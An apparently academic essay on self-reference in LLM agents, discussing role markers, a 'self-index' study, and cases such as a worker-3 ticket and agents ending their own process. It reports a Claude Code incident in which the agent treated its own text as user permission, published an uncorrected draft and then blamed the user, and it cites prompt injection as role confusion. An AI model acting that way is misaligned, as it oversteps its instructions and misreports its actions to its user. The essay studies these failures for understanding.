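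Step 6 does not follow from step 5 on either boundary. Step 5 is about what a call has to contain for the harness to carry it out. The states that lead the model to write the call have the different job of selecting the right call, and they may need to represent things that the call leaves out. Suppose a model has read that its account cannot change a certain folder, so it saves a file somewhere else. The command does not refer to the account, but a state that represented the account may have helped to produce it.

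The same can happen with the model's own role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in messages with different role labels and examined how models represented it. In 13 of 25 models, the representation of the version labeled as the model's own message was distinct from the others. They call this difference a self-index.

They then had some of the models play a guessing game. A message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. If the message has the model's own label, the model should say "Go ahead", and if it has the user's label, the model should guess. Neither reply has to mention the model. The researchers edited the internal states that carry the self-index so that they marked the model's own message as the user's, or the reverse. In every combination of model and instructions that could play the game reliably,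 at least one of these edits shifted the model toward the role the researchers had predicted. A state that marked a message as the model's own therefore helped produce a reply with no "I" in it.

This is a counterexample to the general inference that a model omits whatever its output omits. It leaves open a narrower version of step 6, in which a call can take effect even if the state behind it doesn't represent the agent. Whether the model must represent the agent to choose the right call depends on the task. In the guessing game, the right reply depends on who wrote an earlier message. In the log-file case, once the model was responding to the request, it had to find out which of two files was older, and the answer would have been the same whoever had listed the folder.

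## How the model reads its own earlier messages

In the log-file case it didn't matter who had listed the folder, but in many tasks an agent has to keep track of who wrote what. The harness consumes the model's tool calls, and the model consumes the transcript that the harness builds. After a few steps the transcript may contain the user's request, several of the model's own messages, the text of a web page and the output of a dozen commands.

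Suppose the model's context contains the sentence "I will delete the file." If the model wrote it, the file is probably still there, and the next step is to delete it. If the user wrote it, the agent should leave the file alone. If it comes from a web page, somebody else was writing about some other file, and the sentence has no bearing on the task. Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to the speaker holds in all three cases, but the model can't apply it without finding out who the speaker was.

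By Millikan's context test, "I" is an indexical for a model that reads a transcript, even in sentences that the model wrote. The model needs something that works like a signature to identify which sentences are its own, whereas a person who remembers deciding to delete a file doesn't have to work out who decided.

### Role markers

Role markers distinguish the assistant's earlier messages from the others. According to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*, a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, as any language model does. A chat template turns a list of messages into such a sequence and adds special tokens that show whether each message comes from the system, the user or the assistant.

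The choice of tokens is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Millikan expects this kind of fit between a producer and a consumer of signs, but here the harness produces the signs and the model consumes them.

The template usually also puts a marker at the end to show that the assistant's message comes next. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, because the network can write in any of the roles.

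Markers also affect how much weight a message should have. OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has five roles. If instructions conflict, the system message takes priority, followed by the developer's, the user's, the assistant's own and finally tool output. An instruction on a web page that the agent has fetched should therefore count for less than the same words from the user.

### A test for a self-index

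A marker in the text has no effect unless the model's internal states register it. In their study of the self-index, Li and colleagues tested whether they do. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions that contained no "I", no "you" and no instructions. Each appeared once as the model's own message, once as the user's and once as a system message, and only the template's treatment of that message differed.

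Any two roles might produce slightly different states. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's own role stood apart from both of the others, so at each layer of the network they measured the distances between the states for the three versions and calculated a ratio:

- R(own) = distance(user, system) ÷ average of distance(own, user) and distance(own, system)

R(own) is small when the user and system versions lie close together and the model's own version lies far from both. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user role and the system role. They counted a layer as carrying the self-index if R(own) was the smallest of the three in at least 80 percent of the 75 texts set aside for testing. They counted a model as having a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network carried it.

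Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard. All 25 are open-weight models, meaning their connection strengths are public. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the model's own message was distinct at all 64 layers.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for those messages than for either of the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77 percent for its own messages and at most 7 percent for the rest. The models divided like this:

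| | Recognizes its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 | 6 |
| Has no self-index | 0 | 12 |

If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven recognizers would be among the thirteen models with an index would be C(13,7) ÷ C(25,7), or about 0.004. There were also no recognizers among the models without an index when the message under test answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation. The eight models without an index that could reason in writing before answering still identified at most 8 percent of their own messages as their own.

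Ten points is a lenient threshold, however. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by labeling 17 percent of its own messages and 5 percent of the system's as its own. Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has no index by the 80 percent standard, just missed the threshold, with an average probability of 66 percent for its own messages and 59 percent for others. The pattern in the table holds for any margin of eight points or more, but Moonlight would have been an exception if the margin were slightly smaller.

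### Editing the mark

To find out whether models use the self-index, the researchers changed it. At each layer, they identified the eight directions along which the states for a model's own message differed most from the states for the same text presented as a user message. They then ran the model on one version, replaced the states' values along those directions with values from the other version, and left everything else unchanged.

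The experiment covered six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. When a model's own message was given the user's values, the rate of "you" fell to 7 percent or less in every case. The reverse edit made every model claim some of the user's messages as its own, but the size of the effect varied widely, from closing only 9 percent of the gap between the two rates in one model to overshooting in another. The same edits along random directions changed the rate by at most 15 points. The edited models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers with at least 93 percent accuracy, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

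The guessing game was a harder test because the model is never asked who wrote the message about the secret number. Under one set of instructions, gpt-oss-120b took the right role every time before any edits. Removing the index from its own message switched its role in every game, but adding the index to the user's message switched it in only a fifth of games. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the index had no effect, and adding it changed the role in 5 or 25 percent of games, depending on the instructions. No edit moved a model in the wrong direction.

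EXAONE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B never reached the editing stage. Both models nearly always acted as if they had chosen the number, no matter who had written the announcement. Both had passed the test of recognizing their own messages when asked.

### What sets off the mark

Li and colleagues tested whether any change in the surrounding text would have similar effects. They kept a text in the user role and changed one word in the sentence that introduced it, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". The user and system versions of a text differed somewhat more than the two versions with different introductions did, and the factor was similar in models with and without an index. So a difference in role is not enough to explain why some models set their own messages apart.

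The formatting is more of a problem, because some templates mark the model's earlier messages with more than a role word. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for instance, puts an empty reasoning block before them. When the researchers left this block out and the model answered without reasoning, its rate of "you" fell from 79 to 10 percent, and its own message was distinct at only nine layers, all in the first fifth of the network. By the study's standard, the model would then have no self-index.

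All seven models that recognized their own messages in the main test have templates that add formatting of this kind. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B share the architecture of Qwen3.8-27B but lack its index, and the researchers conjecture that the difference comes from training. But the two older models' templates add no formatting, which could also explain part of the difference.

Extra formatting can't fully explain how models distinguish their own messages. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.8-27B kept its index at most layers even without the empty block, and still identified 63 percent of its own messages as its own. Microsoft's phi-4 has an index although its template adds nothing. Google's Gemma-4-31B, whose template also adds nothing, recognized its own messages when they answered a user's request. The reverse edit also made models identify user messages as their own, although those messages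 had none of the extra formatting. Formatting seems to be one trigger for the mark, and later processing then responds to the mark.

### Role and authorship

The researchers in this study wrote the texts and presented them as the models' own, so the self-index shows how a model treats a message in the assistant role, whoever composed it. In ordinary use, too, the model may not have written all of such a message, because a developer can write the beginning and let the model continue it. Hugging Face recommends this as a way to get answers in a particular format.

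Models also respond differently depending on who wrote a message, even when its role stays the same. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, always in the assistant role. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates them on a few. Each of the five had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in a model that had not yet been trained for chat and in the smallest models.

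Part of the explanation seems to be that a model's own text contains few surprising tokens, meaning tokens to which the model would have assigned a low probability. An internal state that tracks surprise affects how confident the model's next predictions are. Surprise is a relation between a text and the model that reads it, but a state that tracks surprise needs no part that stands for the model. Similarly, the view of the church in Millikan's example needs no part that stands for the viewer.

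G. and Lindsey also found that models can report that someone has inserted text into their answers, but these reports depend on a different mechanism and are also unreliable. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as independent and blockbuster video games, then inserted text in which the model appeared to prefer the option it had not chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With more thorough prompting, it identified up to 95 percent of one kind of insertion. It often returned to its original preference while still claiming the inserted text as its own.

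### Mistaking the source

A model that mistakes its own message for the user's can act on it as an instruction. In January 2026 a programmer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst mistakes. As Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the agent listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the uncorrected draft. When the programmer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message.

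This is close to Perry's mistake at the mirror. The agent took words it had produced for the user's and treated them as permission.

Such a mistake could start in the harness or the model. If the harness stored the model's words under the user's label, the model responded correctly to a false sign, like a vervet that looks up at a false alarm. If the label was right, the model failed as the sign's consumer. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, at first blamed the harness, but then added that people had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, often in very long conversations. His reports are anecdotes and can't settle which part was at fault.

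*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides more systematic evidence that models make this kind of mistake. It found that models tend to judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, even when its role marker indicates someone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants used around several people, includes similar cases from spoken conversation, in which an assistant mistook a nearby speaker for its main user and let that person change a request.

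The finding about style also limits what we can conclude from the self-index. Li and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only the role, so they did not test text in one role that sounds as if it belongs to another. A model might clearly mark its own messages when the text is one of their neutral descriptions, yet still mistake a user's message for its own when the message reads like something the model would write.

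### A name, an indexical or a mark

When the researchers replaced a few values in a model's states, the model treated its own message as someone else's. Part of the state therefore represents the difference between the model's own messages and other people's, or at least varies with it. This makes the self-index unlike the hive in a bee's dance, which is an unarticulated constituent because no part of the dance represents it.

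This doesn't make the self-index a name. Millikan's @RM can occur in any thought about her, which lets her combine those thoughts. The self-index has so far turned up only on messages, where it distinguishes the model's own from the rest. A label that meant something like "mine" could do this without a separate term for the owner. Li and colleagues compare the self-index to the signals animals use to distinguish the effects of their own actions from outside events. A singing cricket, for example, suppresses its response to its own chirps, presumably without having a name for itself.

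The game is the best evidence for something closer to an active self-name. To reply correctly, a model has to connect the fact that the writer of a message chose the number with a rule about what that player should do next, and the self-index helps it make that connection. An active self-name would do the same for the bear and the berry patch. But it would also work for facts unrelated to who wrote a message, and the study did not test any such facts.

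The mark is not an indexical on Millikan's test, because the later layers respond to it without first looking up whose message it is. It might be one on Echeverri's definition, because in each conversation it relates a message to whichever agent is taking part.

The results best fit the idea that the self-index matters only through what later processing does with it. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V-Flash carries the index at every layer, but when it answered without reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 55 percent for its own messages and 54 percent for others, so the processing that produced the answer made almost no use of the index. In Qwen3.8-27B and the two gpt-oss models, the index is still present in the last third of the layers, but the answer depends mainly on earlier layers. We would expect this if Millikan's theory were right, but it supports her only weakly, because anyone who thinks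 that internal states work by affecting later ones would expect it too.

For the mark to represent anything in Millikan's sense, it also needs a function, which depends on how the mark arose. Li and colleagues conjecture that it forms when developers train a model in an agent harness, because success there requires the model to keep its own records apart from everything else, but they haven't tested this. G. and Lindsey found a related effect and tracked it through the training of one model, OLMo-3-32B. It first appeared when the model learned to imitate examples of good answers, and only for text in the assistant role. Ordinary chat training might therefore be enough to produce the self-index too.

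If the mark has such a function, Millikan's theory also suggests what it represents. Suppose a model reads "I have run the tests" under its own mark and goes on to the next step. This succeeds if the agent really ran the tests, whichever network wrote the sentence. A user who switches models halfway through a session would also want the new model to rely on the old one's messages. So the mark probably represents a message as the agent's, and it could be correct even on text that a different network wrote.

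### Agents without the index

Twelve of the 25 models had no self-index. It would be useful to know how well they work as tool-using agents, but Li and colleagues did not check their scores on agent tasks. They compared the index with only one benchmark, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and found no relation among the 16 models with published scores.

A model without an index may still register roles in some other way. Five of the twelve models without one set their own messages apart in some early layers, which the study's standard excludes. Gemma-4-31B is one of the twelve because it showed no index when its own message opened the conversation, but it did show one when the message answered a user's request, as an agent's messages normally do. Tool calls may also be easy to identify without a mark, because in formats such as OpenAI's only the assistant's messages contain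 them.

Agents also seem able to do good work without recognizing it as their own. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to repair real software and asked whether the assistant's messages were theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always said no, even for most of the repairs it had completed successfully. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, which suggests that the question partly measures models' tendency to take credit. Opus 4.6 may still have a self-index that it doesn't use to answer this question, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine the model to check.

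Li and colleagues call agents "the natural next case" for their account. One way to test the account would be to remove the index from an open-weight model while it works through a task. The model should still be able to find and delete the older of two logs, but it would be more likely to misjudge whether the user had already taken on the job when reading a sentence such as "I will delete the file".

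## Information the agent must recognise as being about itself

Suppose a shared queue contains a ticket with the instruction that worker-3 must stop writing to a database. The agent called worker-3 can obey only if something connects that name to that agent. The log-file case did not raise this problem because the request reached only the agent meant to act on it, whereas this ticket reaches every worker. Cases like this are the best reason to think that an agent sometimes has to represent itself.

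### The pupil and the teacher

In *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, Echeverri remembers an angry teacher who shouted, "Please, leave the room!" He looked around and saw Laura, who always had good grades, and Paul, the teacher's nephew. He himself had been struggling to follow the class. He thought the teacher was talking to him, so he decided to leave.

The teacher's order has the same form as Millikan's note, "Close the door, please", which directs its recipient without naming her. But only one person received the note, while everyone in the classroom heard the order, so they couldn't tell just from hearing it who should obey.

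Echeverri explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of information channel. A channel is reflexive relative to a person if, in normal conditions, it always delivers information about that person. Introspection and proprioception, the sense of one's own bodily position and movement, are reflexive. Mirrors and speech are non-reflexive because they also deliver information about other people and things, which is why someone can fail to recognize herself in a mirror. Vision is mixed because it gives information about other things, such as a cup or another person, but always shows where they are in relation to the perceiver.

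Echeverri leaves open whether someone can reach for a glass of water without representing herself. His argument concerns what she does with information she has to reason about. When she sees a ball flying toward her, she can make the viewer explicit and think that the ball is approaching her, which he calls articulation. When the information comes through a non-reflexive channel, she has to rule out the other people it might concern and attach it to herself, as he did in the classroom. He calls this anchoring. Either way, she can then use the thought about herself to decide what to do or just to draw conclusions. Kant, for instance, could have combined the thoughts that he was a philosopher and that he was old.

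Software agents have both reflexive and non-reflexive channels, though Echeverri doesn't discuss them. When a harness refuses a tool call, the rejection message always concerns the agent that made the call. A listing of the current folder is more like vision, since it describes files, but always those in the place where the agent's commands run. Web pages, shared tickets and lists of a machine's processes are non-reflexive.

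### A name that explains too little or too much

Millikan can agree that anchoring takes a special way of thinking about oneself. Echeverri objects that her active self-name can't explain how it works. He relies on two principles about explanation and points out that Millikan uses both herself.

According to the first, when a representation does its job in the world, it does so because of its relation to what it represents. Hannah and Pierre are equally good at reading maps, and both are looking for a restaurant in New York. Hannah has a map of the city, while Pierre has a map of Paris that a joker has labeled as New York. If Hannah finds the restaurant, it is because her map corresponds to the city, whereas Pierre could find it only by luck. Millikan likewise explains bees' success in finding nectar by the correspondence between their dances and its location.

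The second principle is that an explanation should be as specific as what it explains. If a bus killed Johnny, "an object hit him" is not specific enough, since a pillow is an object too. "A bus traveling at the speed of light hit him" is too specific, because it wrongly implies that he couldn't have escaped even if his mother had warned him.

Echeverri wants to explain a pattern. After someone has a thought about himself as himself, he tends to form intentions that are relevant to him. When a barista shouts "Santiago, hot latte!", Echeverri thinks that his latte is ready and intends to pick up the cup. For the classroom, he compares what happened with three alternatives:

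| Context | Santiago's thought | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | He is talking to me | He intends to leave |
| C2 | He is talking to Santiago | He doesn't intend to leave, because he doesn't know that he is Santiago |
| C3 | He is talking to me | He intends to stay, in order to challenge the teacher's authority |
| C4 | He is talking to me | He remembers past bullying and wonders when the teacher will stop |

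Suppose Santiago's concept of himself is a plain name. The rule that *Santiago* stands for Santiago holds in both C1 and C2, so it can't explain why he intends to leave in only one of them. Millikan connects the name to Santiago's abilities and dispositions to act, which excludes C2. But Echeverri argues that this also wrongly excludes C3 and C4, where the same thought doesn't dispose him to leave.

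He prefers the rule that *I* stands for whoever is thinking it. Whatever someone does because of an *I* thought should then presuppose that *I* refers to the thinker. Leaving the room, staying to defy the teacher and wondering when the bullying will end all presuppose this. The rule therefore fits C1, C3 and C4. It leaves out C2 because the rule for a plain name doesn't connect the referent with the thinker.

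A defender of Millikan could reply that Santiago was disposed to leave in C3 and C4 too, but that his other desires and memories masked the disposition. Echeverri grants that dispositions can be masked but thinks the reply misses the point. He cites Hilary Putnam's imaginary super-Spartans, who feel pain and dislike it but suppress every outward sign. Their behaviour results from many interacting mental states, and the same is true of thoughts about oneself. In C4, one self-thought prompted another. Echeverri says that to explain this we need an account of how such thoughts bear on each other before they lead to any action, and that a blocked disposition to walk out doesn't give us one.

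This is a good argument against a name that triggers a fixed response, but Millikan doesn't seem to have proposed such a name. The abilities she has in mind in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* are more than causal dispositions. Someone who knows how to swim doesn't start swimming whenever she thinks of water. In C3, Santiago uses his control over his own body to stay in his chair, and he has no such control over Laura's. An active self-name can also be the middle term of an inference, like any other name, so he can use it to move from one thought about himself to another without acting.

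Echeverri also objects that giving the name a special functional role makes an ad hoc exception to his first principle. But his own rule seems to need something similar. He imagines a Perry who thinks "I am making a mess" but keeps looking for the messy shopper. By the rule, the thought still refers to Perry. The rule can explain why stopping the cart would be appropriate, since that would affect the right person, but it can't explain why Perry's mind uses the thought to stop it. Whichever rule fixes the reference, we still have to explain how the thought is connected to action.

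Echeverri doesn't claim to have shown that his rule is better than other indexical rules, or that every possible thinker needs a concept that follows one. He also allows that a person's lasting conception of herself, which includes facts such as her birthday and where she comes from, may work like a name. His point about anchoring is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the rule. The way a person's body is built guarantees that information gets to the right person when she reaches for a glass, but not when she learns about herself through a non-reflexive channel.

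### Running from a bear

Defenders of the essential indexical have another argument, for a view they call "I"-Orthodoxy. According to this view, the way of thinking that we express with "I" has a special role in causing action, which the ways of thinking that we express with names don't have. The argument has two premises:

- "I"-Needed: an agent can perform some actions only if she has an attitude involving the way of thinking expressed by "I".
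- Contrast: no action requires the way of thinking expressed by any particular proper name.

The first premise needs only one example, so it is compatible with Herman's closing a door to protect Nora while intending only that Nora be safe, with no thought of himself. But the example has to be a kind of action whose instances share more than the agent's way of thinking, or the premise would be trivial. For instance, addressing Superman while thinking of him as Superman trivially requires thinking of him as Superman, but simply addressing him does not, since people can address him while thinking of him as Clark Kent.

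The argument develops its proposed example, fleeing from a bear, in three versions. In the first, François is walking through the woods and wants not to be eaten. Another walker tells him that a bear is pursuing François and is to François's left. He does nothing until he realizes that he is François. This case isn't enough to show that he needs to think of himself as "I". He has a belief about François and a desire about himself, and anyone can think of one person in two ways without realizing it is the same person. For example, someone who wants to speak to Clark Kent may walk past Superman because they don't know that he is Clark Kent.

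In the second version, François wants François not to be eaten. His belief and desire now match, but he still doesn't flee, perhaps because he tried to and was suddenly paralyzed. The third version rules this out, because François isn't even motivated to try. The defenders think the only remaining explanation is that he isn't thinking of himself as "I". His standing still makes sense if we hear that he doesn't know that "I am François" is true, but it remains puzzling if we hear only that he doesn't know that Recanati, which is also his name, is François.

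Cappelen and Dever would explain it differently. In their model, an agent has many third-person intentions and acts on those that match an item in his "action inventory", the things he can do. François's intention may have no match. With a different inventory, the intention that Recanati be at a safe distance from the bear could have one, and he could then act on it and escape without thinking "I".

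The defenders accept that this could happen, but they deny that François would be fleeing. He would be saving himself as he might save Nora, perhaps by closing a door or calling for help. Someone who flees is normally highly aroused. She intends to do something, whereas François would intend only that a certain person be safe. An onlooker would also see her notice the bear and run. A critic could stipulate that the intention "Recanati flees" produces all of this, arguing that anything can cause anything. The defenders answer that, by the same reasoning, the belief that two and two make four could make François flee. They think the stipulated case is impossible, mainly because of our reaction to the third version.

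That reaction fits Millikan's account just as well. In the third version, none of François's thoughts about François is connected to his ability to run. Millikan would say that he lacks a thought containing his active self-name, and she has always held that such thoughts are essential. The defenders identify the way of thinking they mean only as whichever one a person would express directly with "I". Her active self-name fits this description, so she could accept both premises and the conclusion.

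Millikan and the defenders disagree about why "I" is the right word for a person's active self-name. Millikan's explanation is that someone who controls a body controls what it says, including when it says "I". The defenders reply that this explains why a person's active self-name, unlike other names for her, can lead her to say "I". But they point out that it can lead her to say "cat" in the same way, so Millikan's explanation doesn't show why "I" expresses the self-name and "cat" does not. They infer that the active self-name and "I" share a rule, by which each refers to her because she is using it.

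The defenders present this as the best explanation, not as a proof, but there is a simpler one. Whatever her inner term is like, a speaker who wants to talk about herself needs a word that her hearers will take to refer to the speaker, and in English that word is "I". They also acknowledge that the shared rule would not explain why someone needs a thought that refers to her in this way, rather than another, in order to run from a bear.

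Millikan's claim that thoughts contain no "I" therefore survives both arguments. But Echeverri is right that an agent that learns something about itself under a public name can't act on it unless something connects that name with the systems that carry out its actions. Neither argument shows that this connection has to be indexical or in the agent's mind, and in software it can be in several other places.

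### A ticket for worker-3

In a hypothetical case, five agents copy customer records into a shared database. Each has its own harness and container, and the operator has named the containers worker-1 to worker-5. All five read tickets from the same queue. The agent in worker-3 reads a new ticket with the instruction, "worker-3 must stop writing to the database until the repair is finished."

Suppose first that the agent hasn't been given its name, and only the operator's records connect "worker-3" with it. The model can understand the ticket and go on writing, like the pupil in C2. It might ask the other agents which of them is worker-3 and why that agent hasn't stopped, much as Perry chased the messy shopper. It could stop as a precaution, but it would then be considering whether it was worker-3 itself. A rule that every agent stops when a ticket names any worker would avoid the question,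 but it would leave four agents idle for no reason.

In the second set-up, the agent's instructions begin "You are worker-3," so the transcript now connects the agent with that name. "You" is an indexical for the model, which has to take the sentence as addressed to it. The same sentence on a web page should have no effect. Once the model has taken the instruction as addressed to it, it can treat "worker-3" as a name, match it to the same name in the ticket, and conclude that the order applies.

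By the test that Millikan applies to the bee dance, the name in the instructions stands for something, because replacing it changes which agent the instructions identify as their reader. If the operator changed the name to "worker-4", the agent should ignore this ticket and obey the next one for worker-4. If the model uses the name correctly in choosing its tool calls, some of its internal states presumably stand for the agent too, which would answer the objection that the model only compares two strings and doesn't represent itself. The self-index alone wouldn't be enough, since it marks messages as the model's own, and the ticket is someone else's message about the agent.

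This is close to an active self-name, because what the model learns about worker-3 now affects what the agent does. Echeverri would warn against calling it a name too quickly. He argues that when a small child uses her own name where other people say "I", the concept behind the word may still be indexical, and the same could be true of "worker-3". But the agent's behavior gives us no reason to prefer the indexical description. The model has to consult the context to interpret "you", and after that it can reason about worker-3 as it would about anyone else.

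In the third set-up, the agent can look up its name. The command `hostname` prints the name of the machine or container where it runs, here "worker-3". This output names the agent because the command runs in the agent's container. No part of the command stands for the agent, and it would work equally well for any of the five. The command is a reflexive channel as long as it runs in the same place as the agent's other commands. If the agent had first logged in to another machine, it would get the wrong name.

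Once the name is in the transcript, the model is in much the same position as in the second set-up. But it will look up its name only if it treats the ticket as possibly about itself, or if its instructions require it to check its name against every ticket.

The model can also leave the comparison to the shell. Suppose the operator keeps a file of the workers that have to stop, and the model writes this:

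```
grep -qxF "$(hostname)" /shared/stopped || ./write-records
```

The command searches the file for the container's name and writes the records only if the name isn't there. The model could send this command from any of the five containers without knowing which worker it belonged to, and worker-3 would still stop.

In the fourth set-up, the operator sets worker-3's harness to block any call that writes to the database. Those settings connect the restriction to the agent. When the model tries to write, it gets a rejection message and can change its plans without having read the ticket or knowing the agent's name.

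| Set-up | Where the name is connected to the agent | What happens to the writing | Does the model represent the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing tells it its name | The operator's records | It probably continues | Not as worker-3 |
| "You are worker-3" | The transcript | The agent can stop it | Yes, by name |
| The model looks the name up | The container, then the transcript | The agent can stop it after looking | Yes, by name, after looking |
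| The shell looks the name up | The container | It stops | It doesn't have to |
| The harness blocks the write | The harness's settings | The agent tries to write and fails | It doesn't have to |

The operator gets the result she wanted because of the block, but the agent hasn't obeyed the ticket. If the permission rules belong to the agent's supervisors, the supervisors have stopped the agent, as rescuers might carry François away from the bear.

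The set-ups also roughly reproduce Echeverri's dilemma. Without a connection to the agent, the name "worker-3" does too little, while the block does too much because it has the same effect in all circumstances. It may interrupt the agent halfway through a set of related changes that the operator would have preferred it to finish or undo. An agent that recognizes itself in the ticket can finish or undo the changes, ask whether the repair is already over, or arrange for worker-4 to take over its records. Echeverri found this kind of flexibility in C3 and C4, and here a name and some ordinary reasoning seem to be enough for it.

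The case shows that the model may have to represent the agent even if the harness is the consumer of tool calls. When only the line "You are worker-3" in the instructions connects that name to the agent, the model needs such a representation to choose the right calls, because the connection is in the transcript and only the model uses the transcript to decide what to do.

### Ending its own process

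An agent can also come across itself under a description. In another constructed example, a user complains that a computer is slow and asks an agent to end the process responsible. The agent lists the running processes, sees that number 4127 is using most of the processor's time, and ends it, without recognising that this process is its own harness. Perry eventually noticed that the torn sack was his, but this model has no chance to notice its mistake, because the harness has ended and can't return the command's result.

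*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accidents. The researchers had coding agents build software to analyze fly behavior. In two trials with Claude Code, the agent's command for ending a process also matched the agent's own process. Some commands of this kind end every process whose command line contains a given piece of text. The command line that had started the agent included the task prompt, so a word from the task could match both the intended target and the agent.

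In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on research tasks that could take up to a day. In one run, Claude Code tried to clean up duplicate Python processes and shut itself down along with them.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an older case in which an agent had to make sure that its scaffolding program, which did the job of a harness, would restart within five minutes of stopping. The agent guessed wrongly where the program was and wrote a command that could have stopped any process with "scaffolding" in its name. The machine contained only a simulated version of the program, but if the real one had been running there, the command would have ended the agent.

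These reports don't show that the agents couldn't tell which process was their own. An agent might know which one is its own and still write a command that covers too much, just as someone who clears every paper off her desk may throw away her own passport. But the commands could affect the agent without containing a sign for it. An agent can therefore end its own process without realizing whose it is, and in this respect ending one's own process differs from fleeing, at least if the defenders of "I"-Orthodoxy are right.

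The connection can be stored here in places similar to those in the worker-3 case. If nothing tells the model which process runs it, the connection exists only in the operating system's record of which process started which. The operator could put the process number in the instructions, but the harness normally gets a new number each time it restarts, so an old transcript might contain a number that now belongs to a different process or to none.

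If the model looks up the process number, it can use a real indexical. In a Unix shell, `$$` stands for the process number of whichever shell is reading it, much like Echeverri's rule for *I*. But a model that relied on `$$` to avoid ending its own harness could protect the wrong process, because `$$` gives the number of the shell, and the harness is typically the process that started the shell. To find the harness, the model has to know how the two are related, just as a reader of Alvin's postcard needed his signature to know who "I" was.

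The operator can also prevent the accident without telling the model anything. She can run the harness on a different machine, as in the 2023 test, or under an account whose processes the agent doesn't have permission to end.

If the model recognizes the process, it still has to decide what to do. The user may want the computer to run faster even if the agent has to stop. The agent could report what it found and let her choose, or save its work and then end process 4127. The model can reach either decision using only the process number, provided it knows that process 4127 is the one running the agent.

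## When one model serves many agents or its actions are delayed

Millikan's intentions don't need to represent her, because they are always in her own head and always guide her own actions. In software, both where an intention is held and whose action it guides can vary. One network can serve thousands of agents at once, and an operator can give one agent's transcript to another. The time of an action can vary too, since a command may wait for hours before it runs.

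### One command, two containers

Suppose a second agent has the same network and harness program as the agent in the log-file case but runs in a different container. Each agent's user asks it to remove the old log, and in both cases the model writes `rm /app/logs/build-2025.log`. The file is useless in one container, but in the other it is the only record of a failure that somebody is still investigating. The same text removes two different files, and only one of the deletions does harm.

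By Millikan's context test, the path is not an indexical for either shell, although it resembles one because the same rule gives it a different referent in each container. Each shell can use the path without finding out which container it is in. The same is true of each model when it reads its own transcript, where every path belongs to the same container. But an auditor who gets both command histories in a single file can't tell which log is gone until she knows where each command ran. The path is an indexical for her, as a shared self-name was for Millikan's brain reader.

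An agent can end up in the auditor's position. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that at first kept the harness, the session record and the working files in one container. The harness was built on the assumption that whatever the model worked on was in that container too. This became a problem when customers wanted the model to work inside their own private networks, so the engineers moved the harness out. One model and harness can now use several containers, and the harness calls each one like any other tool, with a name and an input. According to Anthropic, deciding where to send work is harder for the model than operating in a single shell, and earlier models weren't capable of it.

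The people of Perry's Z-land would face the same change if they began to travel. They could no longer tell from "It is raining" alone whose windows to close, and they would need a name for Z-land.

A name for the container is not an indexical. The engineers could instead have given the harness a "current container" setting and let it send every command there. The commands would look the same as before, but the model could no longer combine their results without checking which container was current when each command ran. Suppose one result shows that a disk is full, and a later one shows that build-2025.log takes up several gigabytes. If the results come from different containers, deleting the log won't free any space on the full disk. Ball's argument about "now" predicts this kind of mistake. By Millikan's test, the path would then be indexical for the agent's own model.

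### "My container" after a move

Anthropic's design stores the session record outside both the harness and the container. If the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the record and continue from the last event. If the container fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can have a new container set up from a standard recipe. The transcript can therefore describe a container that no longer exists.

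Suppose an agent writes, "I saved the backup in my container." The operator then gives its transcript to a second agent, which has the same network but a different container, and asks it to restore the backup. If the second agent takes "my container" to mean its own, it will look in the wrong place. What the words refer to depends on who is doing the thinking:

| If the thinker is | "My container" in the old message | "My container" in a new message |
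|---|---|---|
| The network | No single container, since the network works in many | No single container |
| One running instance | The container of the instance that wrote the message | The container of the new instance |
| The agent that continues the session | The container it had then | The container it has now |

Someone who thinks the network is the thinker could say that the conversation narrows down the reference, as it does when a person with two offices says "my office". If each running instance is a separate thinker, the second agent is reading someone else's report. If the same agent continues through the session, it is reading its own words, like someone who finds "my apartment" in a diary she kept before she moved. The last two views differ only about whose words these are, since the backup is in the first container on both.

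Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, defends something close to the last view. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model or a hardware instance. On this view, moving the transcript would probably move the agent. Copying it raises a harder problem, because two agents could then continue the same thread. Each could claim to have saved the backup, though only one might still have the container.

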